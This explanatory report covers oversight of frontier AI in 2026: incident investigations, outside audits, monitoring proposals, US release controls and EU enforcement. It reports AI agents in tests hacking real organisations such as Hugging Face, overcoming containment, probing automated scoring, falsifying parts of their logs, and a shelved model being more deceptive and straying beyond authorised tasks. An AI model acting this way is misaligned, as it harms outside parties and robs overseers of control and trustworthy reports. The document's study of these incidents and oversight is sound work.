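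AI reviewers also miss things. Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents and overlooked the group of records that contained the fourth incident. Its staff came across those records while gathering material for METR. AISI has used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and it treats the resulting count as a minimum because the monitor can miss cases.

Understanding why a model acted is harder than finding out what it did. In July, Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when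 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. This matters because a company that blames only a badly configured test will fix the test and leave the model unchanged.

Outside reviewers also corrected part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the models seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Hiding the answers would therefore not have removed the motive. After METR pointed out gaps in the data it had received, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set.

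The investigation had limits that later ones will probably share. METR had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The models under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR examined. Falsification on this scale didn't prevent METR from reconstructing the attack, but it means investigators can't assume that a log is accurate.

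Tracing the attack to OpenAI required records from both companies. Credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but it later had to correct what it had published about the role of other parties, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. If Hugging Face had kept poorer records, or OpenAI had been unwilling to compare records, the two companies might never have established who was responsible.

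Developers can see more of what their paying customers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. These cases show that monitoring can catch misuse early enough to stop it, but not what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because nobody can count the operations it missed. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. If that is right, a company may currently see more of what its models do for customers than of what they do in its own tests.

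### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders see least when a model is used only inside the company that developed it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that few of its staff used. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model. Until the companies disclosed these events, no customer, journalist or independent tester could have examined the models involved.

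When companies let outsiders investigate, they usually decide how much the outsiders may examine and publish. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, which excluded the warnings in May and the later activity on OpenAI's own systems. METR also had no mandate to examine how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR states that, apart from cases noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

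METR took no payment for the work. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and it says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't face this pressure because it wouldn't need an invitation.

Reviewers with more access can catch weak arguments that the public would find hard to judge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. In May, METR (2026) used some non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, and found that the company's report did not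 adequately support this argument. Such access still depends on the company's consent, and the public may not see the evidence. For example, Anthropic removed data from METR's later study of faster research.

Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab that tests models for developers, argues that outside testers need to examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. Such access might reveal signs that a model is treating a task as a test, even when its written output doesn't mention one. Apollo Research warns that without this access, governments and outside testers may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about keeping control of their models. Developers have a reason to refuse, since this access could expose their trade secrets.

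### Watching from outside and examining the staff

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international monitoring body that would look for AI systems operating outside human control, using mostly public information so that it wouldn't have to depend on developers' permission. It could collect conversations that users post online, check internet records for unexpected connections, and compare what an AI system tells its operators with what it does. Its funding would come from outside the AI industry. A project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents from conversations that users shared.

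Bollinger and colleagues, whose proposal draws on 14 interviews with specialists in intelligence, security and AI, acknowledge that public information can't reliably reveal a loss of control as it happens and that much of the best evidence is in companies' private logs. The sign most relevant to the July incidents is an AI system making unexpected connections to outside computers. They rate the feasibility of detecting this as low using public sources, but high if a regulator can demand access. Monitoring public sources would therefore have had a poor chance of catching OpenAI's models before Hugging Face did. It looks more useful for widely used products, whose users can report strange behaviour.

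Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry that AI developers' own staff may be unable to see what their systems do. By the companies' figures, AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, completing most of each task while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

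Their remedy is the *comprehension audit*, which resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. It would work like this:

1. An independent auditor inside the company chooses an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method.
2. The people responsible for it explain how it works and what they found, without help from AI.
3. The auditor grades their understanding.
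4. If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they can pass.
5. A team that keeps failing loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

The auditor would need to examine only a sample. If a team doesn't understand one in 20 of its projects, an auditor who picks 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and picking 60 would raise the chance to 95%. But the audits wouldn't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that fully. OpenAI's staff might have passed an audit on how they trained the research prototype without foreseeing the attack. Bodkin and colleagues also present evidence more about the need for audits than about their effect. In leading open-source AI projects, the code is growing while people write fewer review comments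 per line.

### Consequences for penalties, licences and limits on inputs

Penalties deter developers only if they expect somebody to find out. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed, so without Anthropic's disclosure they would have had no reason to sue. Raising the penalty might only discourage developers from searching their records. A reporting law would help if it covered incidents like these and required developers to look for them.

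Test-based licensing has the same visibility problem. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning that Mythos 5 could misbehave this seriously. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. An agency using the same checks would presumably have approved the model. Licensing would also require many more tests of dangerous abilities, and testing led to all of these incidents. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened their internet access and added live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. A similar pause could make a licensing agency miss its deadlines.

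Limits on chips and training compute are less affected, since they don't depend on observing the model. Requiring developers to report large training runs could also alert a government to an unreleased model. But neither measure would necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes its research prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to the public, so a compute cap that allowed one would probably have allowed the other. The prototype differed because OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents.

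A rule about containment might have done more. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An inspector could check that by examining the network, without knowing what the model was thinking. OpenAI's case is harder because its environment had restrictions and the models overcame them. An inspector would have needed to judge whether the restrictions were strong enough to contain the model, which again requires knowing what the model can do.

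## Government control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic's Fable 5 went on sale, the US government learned of a way around its safeguards and had to judge them. Officials had no licensing law to follow and had published no criteria for judging a company's safeguards. Over the next six months they improvised a system of release controls, which is the best evidence so far of how a government might run one.

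| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and gives it only to selected partners |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a voluntary review of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
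| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House says its review framework is complete but doesn't publish it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord |
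| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for carrying out the accord |

### The June order

The Information reports that Mythos was so good at hacking that Anthropic shared it with a few partners in April instead of releasing it publicly. Until then, the administration had favoured fast innovation with few rules. In early May, some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

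Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Officials had 60 days to work out the details.

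The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence to develop or release one. This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part or if 30 days is too short. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify for review.

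### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic tested those safeguards before the launch with the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

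On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

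The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

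### Whether the order stopped a real danger

The best argument for the order starts with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities. An official who heard of a way around them couldn't know immediately how much it unlocked, and Congress would have taken months to act. The administration also says that Anthropic didn't take Amazon's concerns seriously at first. A suspension is easy to reverse when the company runs the model on its own servers, so acting first and investigating afterwards did limited harm.

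Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call."

Anthropic thinks the danger was minor. When it repeated the Amazon researchers' work, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable was removed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government hasn't published an assessment contradicting it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI wasn't publishing its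 reviews at the time, so the public knows its opinion only from Anthropic.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem. Barring foreigners from the models addresses the government's stated fear that foreign military intelligence would get them, but it doesn't stop an American criminal from using them. Tech Policy Press argues that frontier models are hard to regulate under rules that officials wrote for software people can download, copy and transfer. This mismatch made the order much broader in practice than on paper, and security teams who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems also lost access.

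The order may do longer-term harm if foreign customers decide that American AI is unreliable. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That growth began long before June, so it doesn't measure how many customers the order drove away.

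The order may still have been a reasonable precaution, since officials had to decide before anyone had finished these tests. There is no public evidence that it prevented an attack. Commerce was also concerned with who might get the models rather than what the models might do by themselves. In July, after the controls had ended, Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer during AISI's hacking test.

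### The review of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of control before release, because the government intervened before the public had the model. OpenAI had been showing it to officials for about a month when the administration asked for a limited launch. On 26 June about 20 approved companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI argued that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a full release.

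CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official disputed this description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Sam Altman told CNBC that the talks were a "collaborative back and forth", and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made many changes during them. Without knowing what the changes were, outsiders can't tell whether they made the model safer.

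The review took about six weeks from the first briefings to the public launch, compared with ten months for an ordinary drug application. That pace may not last if the yearly number of new models above 10²⁶ FLOP doubles by 2028, as Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply. At six weeks each, CAISI would have about two reviews under way at a time now and four in 2028. If its staff of roughly 30 did nothing else, it could put about 15 people on each review now but only about eight in 2028.

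It is much harder to say whether the government can recognise a dangerous model. Officials delayed or suspended only two underlying models in these months, and eventually allowed the public to use both. If one frontier model in 20 is dangerous, the chance that at least one of these two was dangerous is only about 10%. No disaster followed their release, but that outcome was likely even if the government's review was useless.

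The review also didn't cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype, which did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face that began two days after GPT-5.6 went on sale.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the review framework on time. The next day it showed the document to invited companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Conner says this leaves questions open, including whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

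The public details of the framework come from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, which can last 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, with no single office in charge.

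The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is strange if the aim is to catch dangers before release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. The omission does spare open-weight developers a review that most of them would find hard to pass. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that these developers were also largely absent from the previews, and that groups on both the left and the right want the White House to publish the framework.

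Some secrecy is justified because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and the Congressional Research Service warns that hackers may target the sensitive information that the government collects. Neither reason applies to basic procedure, such as who makes the decision and how a company can contest it. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official told Axios that the fact that material is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Semafor reports that companies outside the meetings may decline to take part because they know too little about the framework. Secrecy could therefore make the review less effective as well as less fair.

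### Licensing without a statute

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, sets out the main objection in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it, although Congress never voted for this. OpenAI accepted limits two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and Conner thinks every developer understood the threat.

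Kessler's testimony supports him. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. No law requires White House approval, as the White House says, but a company that can expect export controls if it refuses has a strong reason to seek approval anyway.

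People who usually disagree about regulation share this worry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

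Conner's main fear is favouritism. A president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Since February the Defense Department has been fighting to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the June order was really a continuation of this feud.

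The limits on GPT-5.6 count against that suspicion, since they show that Anthropic wasn't the only target. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may simply have cooperated earlier. Published criteria would let outsiders compare the cases. Lutnick's explanations don't help much, because he referred at different times to the risk of models reaching the wrong users and, as Fortune (2026) reported, to Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean almost anything.

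A company that thinks its treatment is unfair has few ways to appeal. The June order creates no rights enforceable in court. The 2018 law behind the export controls exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency, though a company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional. Kessler's bureau sent the June letter privately to one company, without the review by other departments that an export licence application would get. He told Congress that the law didn't require such a review.

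Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process. The critics and the company therefore object more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Several bills before Congress would create a statutory process. Kessler, however, told the committee he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

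### Pressure on the testing centre

A fair process also needs testers who can report unwelcome results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that nobody is legally required to act on its findings. CAISI's budget is less than $15 million a year, according to CNN. Kessler's bureau, which can block a model but relies on CAISI to assess it, has asked for $301 million for enforcement alone.

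The White House has steadily taken more control of CAISI. In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but deleted the notice a few days later at the White House's request, according to CNN. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the centre was told to stop publishing model reviews while officials carried out the June order. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

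By November the centre, renamed CAISSI because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A White House official attributed the October move to coordination problems, which is plausible given how many departments had a role. For example, the Treasury Secretary was the contact for Amazon's complaint even though he doesn't oversee AI testing.

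None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result. But if a politically appointed adviser pressed the testers to clear a favoured company's model, the public would have little chance of finding out. A licensing statute wouldn't prevent this unless it also protected the testers' jobs and required them to publish.

### The September accord

While the framework covers models before release, the accord of 29 September also covers how companies train and monitor them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

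1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them again.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer includes preventing models from unintentionally hacking other systems, so it addresses the July incidents more directly than a release review does. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

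The accord originally had no dates. In December, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on some dates with the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then.

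These deadlines are much earlier than 2028, when compulsory audits start in Illinois. Companies can also easily meet them without making anything safer, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient as Ball's private certifiers would have. A published audit that found serious faults would be good evidence that the accord works, but it is too early for one to exist.

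### The European Union's slower route

Since 2 August 2026, a published EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so these powers mostly apply to models that are already on sale.

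After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed hacking by their agents, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models.

The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers doubt the AI Act covers this conduct. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could point out that the agents attacked real organisations, and the companies could reply that they meant the tests to stay in a simulation. The companies' position looks strongest for research models they never intended to sell, such as OpenAI's prototype. If they are right, the EU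 may have no power under the Act over a model that escapes from a developer's laboratory, even though it can restrict one that behaves badly once customers are using it.

A December investigation would start about five months after the attack on Hugging Face, while Commerce acted against Fable within three days of its release. The comparison is a little unfair, because stopping access to a model takes much less work than establishing whether a company broke the law. Under the slower process, companies can also read the rules in advance, answer the Commission's case and challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. But the Commission hasn't yet had to decide quickly about a model that might be dangerous, so nobody knows whether it could give a company those protections and still act in time.

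### OpenAI holds back its own model

The clearest case in 2026 of a failed safety test stopping a release was a company's own decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes this explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

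A federal review might have missed these faults. The June order sets up tests of hacking ability, and a model can deceive its users without being an exceptional hacker. OpenAI's staff also knew the model well and could stop the release without persuading a court or another department.

Shelving the model was costly, so it is evidence that a company will sometimes put its own safety standards ahead of a launch date. It is weaker evidence that companies will do so when a rival is about to overtake them or a replacement is far from ready. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost only a month or two. OpenAI also wrote the standards and ran the tests, and it can change both. It has promised to hire an auditor by the end of December, who could check whether Astra met the standards that stopped the earlier model if OpenAI shares both sets of results.
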